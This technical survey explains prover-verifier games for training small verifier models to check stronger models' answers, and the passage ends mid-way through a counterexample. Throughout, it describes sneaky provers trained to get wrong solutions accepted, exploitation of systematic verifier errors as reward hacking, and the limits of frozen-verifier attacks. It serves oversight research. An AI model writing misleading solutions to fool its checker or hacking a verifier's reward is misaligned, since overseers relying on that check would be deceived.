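# Training objectives for prover-verifier games and which ones yield useful verifiers

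## Provers, verifiers and what makes a verifier reliable

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models together so that one learns to check the other's work. The prover writes a solution, proof or argument, and the verifier judges whether it is correct. The verifier is usually smaller and weaker than the prover, which earns reward at least partly for convincing it. Training therefore pushes the prover towards anything the verifier accepts, including mistakes, and pushes the verifier to reject those mistakes.

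Prover-verifier games come from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists have developed since the 1980s. In that theory, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trusted but limited verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier follows a procedure designed by people. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks for both roles and lets the verifier learn its own procedure. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) applies the game to large language models and school mathematics.

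Models now give users answers that the users could not have produced themselves, and checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A verifier that takes little compute could filter a strong model's answers, supply the reward for training another model, or help a reader who has little time. But its approval must be evidence that an answer is correct, even when the prover has been trained extensively to get wrong answers accepted. This depends on the two models' objectives, which of them adapts to the other, and the examples the verifier learns from.

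In a word problem from the appendix of Kirchner and colleagues' paper, Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and two bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet, splitting the cost of the paint evenly. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The total area is 1,150 square feet, which takes 2.875 gallons, so they need to buy three gallons for $150, or $75 each. A prover trained to mislead wrote a solution that adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. It then rounds up to four gallons, with a sensible explanation for rounding up, and arrives at $100 each. Every step after the division follows from the one before. A verifier can catch the error by redoing the division, even if it can't solve the problem unaided, but it will accept the solution if it has learned to respond to orderly layout and plausible steps.

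### Losses, rewards and two kinds of error

Training aims to lower a loss or raise a reward. The verifier typically gives each solution a score between 0 and 1, called the solution's convincingness, which is its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gave to the true label, correct or incorrect. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 for a correct solution and about 2.3 for an incorrect one, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

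The prover's reward is based on the verifier's score. In language-model games, the prompt commonly assigns one prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, its task is to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in the sneaky role, with incorrect ones. A solution is role-aligned if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. Proposals differ in how they combine the score with role-alignment, and some don't use roles.

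When a verifier accepts solutions that score above a set threshold, three ratios describe its performance. Recall is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Specificity is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to use an accepted solution. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

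Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 4% of incorrect ones. On balanced data, half correct and half incorrect, its precision is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.04}\approx 96\%.$$

Now let the prover train against this verifier until half of its wrong solutions fall among those the verifier accepts. Nothing about the verifier has changed, and it still accepts 95% of correct solutions. Its precision has become

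$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.50}\approx 66\%.$$

One in three accepted solutions is now wrong, up from one in twenty-five. Precision also changes with the share of solutions that are correct, even when no one attacks the verifier. The original verifier's precision is about 86% if a fifth of the solutions are correct and about 99% if four fifths are. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that share. Recall and specificity do not depend on it, though specificity depends heavily on who wrote the wrong solutions.

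Whether a prover can raise the share of wrong solutions that a verifier accepts from 4% to 50% depends on what the accepted 4% have in common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, separates random errors from systematic ones. Once we know whether a solution is correct, a random error has nothing to do with its content, so a prover cannot aim for it. A systematic error depends on some property of the solution, such as a format, a keyword or a false division in an otherwise careful text. If the prover can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it, the prover can exploit the error, and the acceptance rate can rise well above the initial 4%. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the prover raises the verifier's score without producing what the score should measure.

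A verifier's requirements therefore depend on how it is used. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, draws a distinction that also applies to text. Good average accuracy is enough for ranking candidates that were generated without any search against the verifier, but a verifier used as a training reward must have "no exploitable region", because the search during training will find even a rare one.

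### Completeness and soundness

In the theory of interactive proofs, a verifier should be both complete and sound. Anil and colleagues define a verifier as complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and as sound if no prover can trick it into accepting a false one. A useful verifier needs both properties, because one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

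Completeness requires only one cooperative prover, so producing that prover establishes it. Soundness must hold against every prover, so no finite number of failed attacks can establish it. Anil and colleagues restate the two conditions as the possibility of perfect recall and the guarantee of perfect precision. The verifier should be able to accept every true claim when given the right proofs, and should never accept a false claim, whatever proof it is given.

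Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, follow the standard practice of allowing some error, because learned models will not be perfect. The verifier must accept each true claim, with the right prover, with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$. It must reject each false claim with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$ whatever the prover does, and $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s$ must be below 1. This last condition excludes every verifier that ignores the text. For example, a verifier that accepts each claim with probability 0.7 without reading anything has $\epsilon_c=0.3$ and $\epsilon_s=0.7$, which add up to exactly 1.

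For language models, the definitions require two further decisions, the first of which is which provers to count. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, since the verifier will check answers from those models. Their experiments relax this further, to a low false-positive rate against attacks with limited optimisation. This is sensible to measure, but it is much weaker than soundness in the original sense, and a verifier that meets it may still fail against a stronger model or an attacker that optimises for longer.

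The other decision is whether completeness requires the prover to be right. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to give a correct solution to every problem and the verifier to accept it. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call this unnatural, because a prover can get some problems wrong and still write checkable proofs for those it gets right. Their version only requires the verifier to accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. This is better for judging a verifier, since it does not count the prover's failures against the verifier. Completeness here therefore means that a prover can get correct claims accepted, and the prover's accuracy is a separate matter.

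### Moving together or committing first

Game theory describes the point at which training might settle as an equilibrium, and there are two candidates. Write $L_v$ and $L_p$ for the losses of verifier and prover, $v$ and $p$ for their strategies. If both choose simultaneously, the natural concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone:

$$v^*=\arg\min_v L_v(v,p^*),\qquad p^*=\arg\min_p L_p(v^*,p).$$

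If one player commits first and the other replies, the concept is the Stackelberg equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which studies a related game, defines it as the leader's best strategy on the assumption that the follower will respond as well as it can. With the verifier leading,

$$v^*=\arg\min_v L_v\big(v,p^*(v)\big),\qquad p^*(v)=\arg\min_p L_p(v,p).$$

The only difference between the formulas is that the verifier takes the prover's strategy as fixed in the first, while in the second the prover's strategy $p^*(v)$ changes with the verifier's.

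If neither player commits first, the game can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium where the verifier checks nothing. Suppose the verifier ignores the prover's text and guesses from the problem alone. The prover gains nothing by writing better proofs, so it may as well write noise, and the verifier's best response to noise is to ignore it. Neither player can improve by changing strategy alone. A verifier that commits first can escape this equilibrium by adopting the rule "accept a solution if every calculation in it holds up", which gives a prover that wants acceptance a reason to write correct calculations. Committing first also means the verifier has to account for how the prover will exploit gaps in its rule. For example, a rule that misses false divisions is a bad one to commit to, because the prover's best response is to include a false division.

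A verifier-leading equilibrium thus comes close to satisfying soundness. However, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, there is no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently for large neural networks, and training only approximates the order of play.

### A round of training

The approximation works in rounds and requires a set of problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues split their set in half so that the verifier and the prover never train on the same problem.

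1. The untrained prover writes many solutions to each of the verifier's problems. A grading program compares each final answer with the known one and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The verifier trains on a balanced mix of the two.
2. The developers freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Each attempt comes with a randomly chosen role, helpful or sneaky, and the reward depends on the verifier's score and on the correctness of the answer.
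3. The new prover, in both roles, writes solutions to the verifier's problems. These replace part of the verifier's old training data, so that the total per problem stays the same.
4. Both models go back to their starting weights, and the next round begins with the new data.

Only the verifier's training data carries over from one round to the next. This is a reason to keep old solutions in it, because a verifier trained only on the latest deceptions would have no examples of the earlier ones. Kim and Lee also draw on all earlier rounds but double the weight with each successive round, so by the third round the newest solutions make up four sevenths of the data. Anil and colleagues alternated small updates to the two networks instead of using long rounds.

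The label in the first step depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. Suppose a solution to the paint problem miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 2.5, rounds up to three gallons and still gets $75 each. The grading program marks it correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that such a solution is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. A verifier trained on these labels learns to predict whether the answer is right, which usually but not always matches whether the steps are right.

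### Why accuracy during training proves little

Anil and colleagues warn against treating a verifier as successful because it classifies nearly all of its training solutions correctly at the end of a round. High accuracy can come from a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the correct label, as a poker player's twitch does with a bluff.

After the first round of the two-role game, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's data come from the helpful prover and most of the incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. If the two provers write in recognisably different styles, a condition known as separation, the verifier can classify solutions by author without checking whether they are correct. Suppose the helpful prover is right 95% of the time and the sneaky prover 5%, and each supplies half the data. A verifier that only recognises the author is then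 95% accurate. But the developers presumably wanted to use it on the helpful prover's solutions, and there it accepts every one, including the incorrect ones, so its specificity is zero. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions from fully separated provers teach the verifier nothing useful about correctness. If so, separation would harm the next round of training as well as making the accuracy figure misleading.

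A verifier that does check solutions may also seem more reliable than it is because it has not been tested against a strong attack. Its error rate is measured on the solutions it has been given, and training the prover changes those solutions. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. They argue that these rates may understate how often a model in training finds exploitable errors, but note that no one has measured this directly.

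A perfect test record is only weak evidence that a verifier is reliable. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which probes reward verifiers with generated test cases, cautions that a false-positive rate of zero applies only to the cases tested. If the cases are a random sample, accepting none of 300 wrong solutions is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. But that bound applies only to wrong solutions of the same kind, and a prover may write different ones after a few thousand steps of searching for errors the verifier accepts.

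### Tests of a verifier, and their blind spots

The most direct remedy is the frozen-verifier test, which Anil and colleagues proposed. The experimenters stop training the verifier, keep optimising the prover or its messages against it, and count the errors it accepts. In one form of the test, the prover continues to train. In the other, the experimenters start from the prover's message and use a powerful numerical optimiser to adjust it directly to raise the verifier's score. Both forms remove the old signs of error that the verifier could rely on, since optimising against the verifier favours messages without them. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find. The second form also suits their setting better than most, because their messages were lists of real numbers, which an optimiser can adjust slightly in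 any direction. Text consists of separate words, which makes it much harder to optimise this way.

Kirchner and colleagues train new sneaky provers, which share no weights with the helpful prover, and count the training steps until an attacker finds an exploit. An attacker with a sneaky role has found one when 95% of its solutions are incorrect and its incorrect solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. An attacker rewarded for the verifier's score alone has found one when its accuracy falls below 20%. A higher step count is better because it means the verifier took more training to exploit, but the count depends on the attacker's reward, settings and starting point. A failed attack shows only that the attacker found no exploit within its training budget, and one may still exist. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks "far from complete".

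Balanced best-of-n measures how often the verifier gives its highest score to a correct solution when exactly half of the n solutions to a problem are correct. The balancing means that a random pick is right 50% of the time, rather than 90% of the time with a prover that is right nine times in ten. Larger values of n test the top end of the verifier's scores, where a single overrated wrong solution can make the pick wrong. Suppose that 4% of wrong solutions share a flaw that earns them a higher score than any correct solution, and that the verifier ranks everything else perfectly. With n = 2, the pick is wrong 4% of the time. With n = 64, it is wrong about 73% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 32 wrong solutions has the flaw.

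This makes balanced best-of-n much more sensitive than plain accuracy, but the wrong solutions in it usually weren't written to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues drew theirs from the helpful prover, so the test shows how well the verifier judges solutions from a cooperative prover. It leaves out problems that the prover almost always or almost never solves, because they don't yield enough of both correct and incorrect solutions. It also measures only ranking, so a verifier can rank the best solution first and still accept all 64 at its threshold.

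Hammond and Adam-Day run the trained models ten times on each test input and report the share of inputs where the verifier's verdict is wrong in all ten runs. This separates verifiers that an average would treat as equal. A verifier that errs 5% of the time on every input has the same average error as one that always errs on 5% of the inputs, but the worst-case loss, the error on the input where the verifier does worst, is 5% for the first and 100% for the second. A prover that can find or steer towards the bad inputs can reliably exploit only the second verifier. However, the measure can make an indecisive verifier look reliable. A verifier that decides by coin toss is wrong all ten times on only about one input in a thousand, and an input on which the verifier fails nine times out of ten does not count at all. The measure is therefore meaningful only alongside precision and recall, which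 Hammond and Adam-Day also report. It also tests the verifier only against the provers as they were at the end of training, without any new attack.

The last test, human judgement, assesses the prover's text rather than the verifier. It measures legibility, which is how well people can judge whether a solution is correct by reading it. In the main study by Kirchner and colleagues, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether the solution itself, not just the final answer, was right. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged the solutions in the order of the training rounds over about a month, so any change from round to round could have come from the readers' practice or fatigue as easily as from the text. Kirchner and colleagues mark the plots from that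 pilot as potentially flawed.

A solution can be clear to a person and still hit a blind spot in the verifier model, so a good result with readers is not evidence that the verifier is sound. If the prover trained only against a small model, the result also doesn't show that readers would withstand a prover trained to fool them. Readers are fallible verifiers too. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person's reliability as a function of effort, mental load and expertise, with fatigue limiting the number of checks. In its analysis, more checks catch more false claims, but each check is also a chance to reject a true one by mistake. A 45-second limit sharpens this trade-off. If a reader carries out each check correctly with probability 95%, and one failed check means rejection, a correct solution may survive ten checks only about 60% of the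 time.

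## The original log-loss game and the order of play

Anil and colleagues built their game around yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover receives the problem and sends one message, and the verifier then gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover argues for "yes" on every problem, and the verifier can use its message as evidence or ignore it. This differs from language-model games, where the prover produces an answer that can itself be right or wrong.

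Because the verifier cannot ask questions, the game resembles the proofs that define NP, a class of problems whose solutions may take a very long search to find but are quick to check. Sudoku on large grids is an example. Anil and colleagues point out that such problems make it easy to choose a suitably weak verifier. A small network can check a solution but cannot search for one, so it can do better by using the prover's message.

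### Two losses that differ only on false claims

Write $y$ for the true answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the message and $p_v$ for the verifier's probabilities. The losses are

$$L_v=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)\big],\qquad L_p=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)\big].$$

The verifier's loss is ordinary cross-entropy. The prover's loss has the same form, except that a fixed 1 replaces the true answer, so it falls as the verifier assigns more probability to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

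Let $q$ be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the correct answer is "yes", both losses equal $-\log q$, so the prover does best by helping the verifier recognise this. If the correct answer is "no", the verifier's loss is $-\log(1-q)$ and the prover's is still $-\log q$, so one can only fall if the other rises. At $q=0.9$, both losses are about 0.1 on a true claim, while on a false claim the prover's is still about 0.1 but the verifier's is about 2.3. Cooperation on true claims should teach the verifier to accept valid proofs, which raises recall, and conflict on false claims should teach it to reject bad proofs, which protects precision. Only the verifier's loss depends on the correct answer, so developers need labels to train the verifier but not to reward the prover.

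The logarithm also keeps the prover learning when it is losing. Suppose the verifier computes a raw score $\ell$ and converts it to a probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ that the claim is true. The slope of $-\log q$ with respect to $\ell$ is $-(1-q)$. If the verifier is 99% sure that the claim is false, the slope is $-0.99$, close to its maximum magnitude of 1, and it vanishes only as $q$ approaches 1. A simpler loss such as $1-q$ has slope $-q(1-q)$, which is about a hundred times smaller at the same point and would give the prover almost no training signal. Anil and colleagues prefer the log loss because its gradient vanishes only once a model has achieved its aim.

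### Eight orders of play

These losses can lead to a careful verifier or a useless one, depending on which network commits first, meaning it fixes its weights, and on when the problem is revealed. A network that commits after the problem is revealed can tailor its weights to that problem, while one that commits earlier needs weights that work across the whole range of problems. Anil and colleagues examine, for each of the eight possible orders, whether reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound verifier.

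| Order of moves | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound verifier? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, then problem | No | Coordination failure |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
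| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, then prover and verifier together | No | Trivial verifier |

Half of the orders of play fail because the verifier knows the problem before it chooses its weights. It can then ignore the message and always return the right answer to that problem. This "trivial verifier" has zero loss but has not learned to check anything. The practical counterpart is memorisation, where a verifier trained for long enough on a few hundred problems can store their answers and reach a very low training loss. A large supply of varied problems makes this harder, because the same weights must also work on problems the verifier has not seen.

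### Why the verifier should commit first

The result for verifier-first play assumes that the verifier can adopt at least one deterministic rule that is both complete and sound. A verifier that commits to such a rule has zero loss, because the prover's best response on true claims is to send a valid proof, and on false claims no message will make the verifier accept.

The verifier's loss is above zero if its rule is incomplete or unsound. If the rule is incomplete, there is a true claim that no message can get the verifier to accept with certainty. If the rule is unsound, there is a false claim with a message that fools the verifier, and a prover that responds optimally will send that message. A verifier that takes the prover's response into account will therefore choose a complete and sound rule. The argument works whether the prover fixes its weights before seeing the problem or tailors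 each message to the problem.

The log loss can be infinite, which causes a technical difficulty. A perfectly sound verifier gives probability 0 to every false claim, so the prover's average loss over all claims is infinite whatever it does. The prover therefore has no incentive to give valid proofs even for the true claims. Anil and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating true and false claims separately in their argument. Restricting the verifier to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 removes it altogether.

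The assumption that a perfect rule exists is a more serious limitation. The best verifier that a small network can represent will usually make some mistakes, and the theorem does not cover that case. Hammond and Adam-Day later proved that the result can fail once the verifier may randomise and make occasional soundness errors. Kirchner and colleagues extended the result by proving a verifier-first theorem for solutions that may be right or wrong, with weaker conditions on the losses and rewards. Their theorem still concerns perfect completeness and soundness, and assumes a prover that can represent any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions.

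### What simultaneous play leaves open

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a complete and sound pair of strategies is still an equilibrium. The verifier already has zero loss, and the prover can't improve on its valid proofs or find a false one that convinces the verifier. But it is also an equilibrium for the verifier to ignore the messages and the prover to send noise. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, because neither model can adopt a proof system on its own.

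Anil and colleagues nevertheless searched for Nash equilibria in their experiments, because training a verifier that leads requires calculating how the prover would respond to each small change in the verifier's weights, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks. They also proved that every verifier-leading equilibrium of the game is a Nash equilibrium. A search for Nash equilibria therefore includes the good outcomes, but one still has to check whether training has reached one of them.

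The frozen-verifier test checks for a verifier-leading equilibrium by freezing the verifier and attacking it in two ways. The first attack trains a prover further against the frozen verifier. This corresponds to the order of play verifier, prover, problem, because the prover must find one set of weights for all problems. The second attack optimises a separate message for each problem, which corresponds to the order verifier, problem, prover. If neither attack makes the verifier accept a false claim, and it still accepts every true one, its loss is as low as it can be and training has plausibly found a verifier-leading equilibrium.

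### Why a prover that moves first hides what it knows

In the remaining order, the prover commits first, the verifier responds, and then the problem is revealed. This does not work well, even though the verifier has a fixed opponent to study. Anil and colleagues show why with a game small enough to solve by hand.

The problem $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer is "yes" exactly when $x=1$. The prover sees $x$ and sends a message of 0, 1 or 2. It chooses between an informative strategy, which sends the value of $x$, and an uninformative one, which always sends 2. The verifier's rules use only the message. The verifier can accept only message 1, always reject, always accept, or mix these three rules at random.

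Suppose the prover commits to the informative strategy. The verifier's best response is to accept message 1 and reject the rest, which makes the verifier's loss zero. The prover's loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\log 1)+\tfrac12(-\log 0)=\infty.$$

It succeeds completely when the claim is true, but when the claim is false the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero. Now suppose the prover commits to sending 2 every time. The message reveals nothing, so the verifier does best to mix "always accept" and "always reject" equally, which puts the probability of "yes" at one half. The prover's loss is

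$$\tfrac12(-\log \tfrac12)+\tfrac12(-\log \tfrac12)=\log 2\approx 0.69.$$

(Anil and colleagues give this value as 1, which is the same quantity in base-2 logarithms.) A prover that moves first therefore sends 2 every time, and the verifier can do no better than toss a coin. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

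The example doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. If the verifier never goes below 5% or above 95%, the informative prover's loss is about 1.52, still more than twice the loss from saying nothing. Half of the claims are true, so a verifier that responds as well as it can must give "yes" an average probability of one half, however much the prover reveals. Information only raises the probability for true claims and lowers it for false ones. Since $-\log q$ rises much faster towards $q=0$ than it falls towards $q=1$, the prover loses more on the false claims than it gains on the true ones.

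With the simpler loss $1-q$, the gains and losses would cancel exactly, and the prover's average loss would be one half no matter what it revealed. The prover would then have no reason either to hide information or to share it. Changing the loss is therefore not enough to fix this order of play.

### How gradient descent avoids the trap

Neural networks shift probabilities in small steps that lower the loss, rather than choosing outright between two strategies. Anil and colleagues therefore analyse a gradual version of the same game, the binary erasure channel, named after a channel in information theory that either delivers a bit intact or blanks it out. The prover cannot send 1 when $x=0$ or 0 when $x=1$, but it can always send a blank. A message of 1 is therefore proof that the answer is "yes".

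Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends 1 when $x=1$, and $b$ the probability that it sends 0 when $x=0$. Assume also that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that it is always close to its best response to the current prover. Apart from a small correction for smoothing, it then accepts every 1, rejects every 0, and gives a blank the probability

$$q_2=\frac{1-a}{2-a-b},$$

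which is the share of blanks that come from true claims.

In ordinary training, the prover's gradient treats $q_2$ as a constant. On true claims, sending a proof instead of a blank then lowers the prover's loss, because the verifier trusts proofs more than blanks. On false claims, sending a blank instead of a 0 also lowers it. So $a$ rises and $b$ falls. As more true claims come with proofs, a blank becomes stronger evidence that the claim is false. When the verifier sees a blank, it gives the claim a one-half probability of being true at $a=b=0.5$, but only one tenth at $a=0.9$, $b=0.1$. By the end, $a=1$, so the prover proves every true claim and the verifier accepts only proofs, apart from the small smoothing error.

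A prover that takes the verifier's reaction into account also lowers $b$, but it lowers $a$ instead of raising it. Suppose the prover always sends blanks ($a=b=0$), so that its average loss is 0.69, and consider a change to $a=0.5$. If the verifier kept its old rule, the prover's loss would fall to 0.52. But half of the true claims now come with proofs, so the verifier lowers its probability that a claim with a blank is true from one half to one third, and the prover's loss rises to 0.82. A prover whose gradient includes this reaction therefore keeps sending blanks. If the gradient leaves the reaction out, the prover makes the change and ends up with a higher loss, and sending even more proofs still appears to lower it.

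Anil and colleagues prove that, away from the boundary, a prover of this kind always lowers both $a$ and $b$, until it sends only blanks. Ordinary training also lowers $b$ but raises $a$. The relative speed of learning does not explain this difference, because the verifier responds equally well to the current prover in both cases. The difference comes from whether the prover's update takes the verifier's future response into account. Standard gradient descent ignores that response, which protects the simultaneous game from flood-the-zone. A prover that could anticipate how its messages would change the verifier's training would again have a reason to withhold information.

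The convergence proof for the erasure channel requires a verifier that learns much faster than the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day note that standard methods for finding a verifier-leading equilibrium instead require the prover to update faster and the verifier's gradient to include the prover's expected response. The proof works without these conditions because simultaneous training happens to reach the desired equilibrium for the erasure channel.

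The convergence result also depends on two features of the channel. First, every permitted message has a positive probability at the start, so the verifier sees some genuine proofs from the beginning and has an incentive to use the messages. Second, the channel prevents the prover from sending a false proof, so the verifier only has to learn which message is the proof. In most real tasks, the prover can send the same text for a true claim and a false one, so the verifier must compare the text with the problem. The convergence result does not show that a verifier trained by gradient descent will learn to do this.

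### Two experiments

The first experiment used the erasure channel with 16 possible messages and small networks for the prover and verifier. The restriction on sending false proofs must have applied to the attacks too, because an attacker free to send 1 on a false claim would always succeed. Anil and colleagues compared the game with a collaborative baseline in which the prover's loss, like the verifier's, used the true answer, so the prover always tried to help.

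They then ran both forms of the frozen-verifier test on both verifiers. One form gave the prover 500 more training steps, and the other used L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. The game-trained verifier had perfect precision and recall against both attacks. The baseline verifier also accepted every true claim, but under attack it accepted every false one too.

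The baseline fails because a cooperative prover and verifier can agree on any code. Message 7 might come to mean "yes", although the channel lets the prover send it for either value of $x$. While the prover is honest, the verifier trusts message 7 and has perfect accuracy. A prover can then get a false claim accepted just by sending 7. In the game, the prover would already have tried this during training, and the verifier would have learned to reject the message.

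The published results for the baseline contain a labelling error. The tables for both experiments list its precision as 0.0 and its recall as 1.0, which is impossible because a verifier that accepts every true claim must have a precision above zero. In the captions, Anil and colleagues describe the zero as specificity, which is consistent with a verifier that accepted every claim, true or false. Its precision on balanced data would have been 50%.

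Anil and colleagues continued training in the game until the frozen verifier reached precision and recall of 1. Its perfect score therefore shows that training can lead to a reliable verifier in this game, but gives little indication of what a fixed amount of training would produce. They also found that the choice of optimiser, a large batch size and wider networks were crucial, even for a problem this small.

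The second experiment, FindThePlus, let the verifier check the prover's claim against a picture. Each picture was a 10-by-10 grid of red or blue pixels containing one plus sign, three pixels high and wide. The prover always claimed that the plus was blue. It saw the whole picture and sent the verifier a message of 32 numbers. The verifier used these numbers to position four small windows on the picture, and a linear classifier then judged what the windows showed. The verifier thus depended on the prover to know where to look, but it could examine the pixels there itself.

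After training, the prover directed the verifier to the plus if it was blue, and otherwise to the patch that looked most like a blue plus. In the second case, the verifier rejected the claim. This is good evidence that the verifier was checking what it was shown, since it had to tell a real blue plus from the prover's most misleading evidence.

Under attack, the verifier's recall stayed at 1.0. Its precision was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against messages optimised for each picture. The confusion between precision and specificity hardly matters here, because with perfect recall on balanced data a specificity of 0.99 also gives a precision of about 0.99. The collaborative baseline again rejected no false claims, so letting the verifier see the evidence was not enough to make it check that evidence. The windows showed real pixels, but a helpful prover could still have signalled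 the answer through its choice of patch, for example by pointing to a corner when the plus was red.

The verifier's performance under attack fluctuated throughout training, so Anil and colleagues chose the saved version with the highest accuracy against optimised messages. They reported the best of four runs with different random seeds. Developers could reasonably select a verifier this way, but they would then need fresh attacks to estimate its reliability. The reported 0.99 is likely to be optimistic because it was measured with the same kind of attack used to select the verifier. It also reflects only one of the four runs.

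The comparison with the baseline is more convincing than the exact score. The difference between 0.99 and 0 appeared in both tasks and is too large for the choice of seed or saved version to explain easily. It supports the central claim that a verifier needs an opponent during training. It does not show that the method can discover checks people don't already know, because both tasks had an obvious one. Anil and colleagues name problems without an obvious check as future work. They also warn against deploying a verifier before training reaches an equilibrium, because their theory does not describe how the models behave before that point.

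### Aids to training

Anil and colleagues also used several practical measures, which they describe as helpful but not essential. One was to update the verifier more often than the prover, five times as often in the erasure game. This helps early in training, when the messages are still close to noise and the verifier might learn to ignore them. A verifier that learns quickly can pick up even a weak connection between messages and answers before the prover changes its behaviour.

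Later in training, the prover may need more updates instead. In FindThePlus, the two models began with one update each per step. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75% for 20 consecutive steps, the prover got one more update per step, up to 15. According to Anil and colleagues, this speeds up the change from a nearly robust verifier to a fully robust one. A nearly robust verifier has few remaining weaknesses, so the prover must search longer to find them. The extra updates also bring training closer to verifier-first play, in which the prover has time to respond fully to each version of the verifier.

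Label smoothing keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain by training it towards probabilities slightly above 0 or slightly below 1. Anil and colleagues used a smoothing coefficient of 0.05 in FindThePlus, and the convergence proof for the erasure game relies on a similar term. Smoothing keeps the prover's loss finite on false claims, so a few hopeless cases cannot dominate the average. However, the verifier never gives a false claim a probability of exactly zero, so soundness depends on the acceptance threshold.

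The last aid was to train the prover to solve the problem before the game began. Its first messages then contained some information about the answer, which made the verifier less likely to ignore them. In FindThePlus, 100 steps of this pretraining brought the prover to about 80% accuracy and sped up later training considerably. In the erasure game, pretraining made no difference, probably because the task was simple.

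When Anil and colleagues pretrained the FindThePlus prover until it stopped improving, the final results got worse. They connect this with neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers late in training to represent all examples of a class in nearly the same way. A prover in that state might retain the colour of the plus but lose its position, which is required to check the claim. Pretraining also carries a risk because early messages that reveal the answer directly let a verifier score well without checking. Adversarial training then has to remove the shortcut that first led the verifier to use the prover's messages.

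## Worst-case losses and verifiers that ask questions

The guarantee for verifier-first play covers only verifiers that never accept a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that such verifiers can check only problems in NP, which limits the one-message game. Deterministic verifiers have the same limit. A verifier that asks random questions and tolerates a small risk of error can check every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

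Randomness and small errors are therefore worth allowing, but the equilibrium theorem no longer holds with them. A prover and verifier form a valid pair if their completeness and soundness errors satisfy $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. Hammond and Adam-Day claim that, in this setting, a valid pair need not be a verifier-leading equilibrium of the log-loss game, and such an equilibrium need not be a valid pair.

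### A counterexample with four problems

In their example, the problem $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is true if $x$ is odd. The prover sees $x$ and sends a number, using one of three strategies:

| Prover's strategy | $x=0$ | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier also has three rules and can randomize among them. It can accept messages 1 and 2, accept messages 0 and 1, or accept every message.

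Suppose the verifier chooses between two rules: with probability 5/8 it accepts messages 1 and 2, and with probability 3/8 it accepts 0 and 1. If the prover sends the parity, every true claim comes with the message 1, which both rules accept, so the completeness error is zero. On a false claim the prover can only send 0, which succeeds with probability 3/8, or 2, which succeeds with probability 5/8. The soundness error is therefore 5/8. The pair is valid, as validity allows some soundness error, but it is not an equilibrium, because switching from parity to fold raises the prover's chance of success at $x=2$ from 3/8 to 5/8 and changes nothing else.

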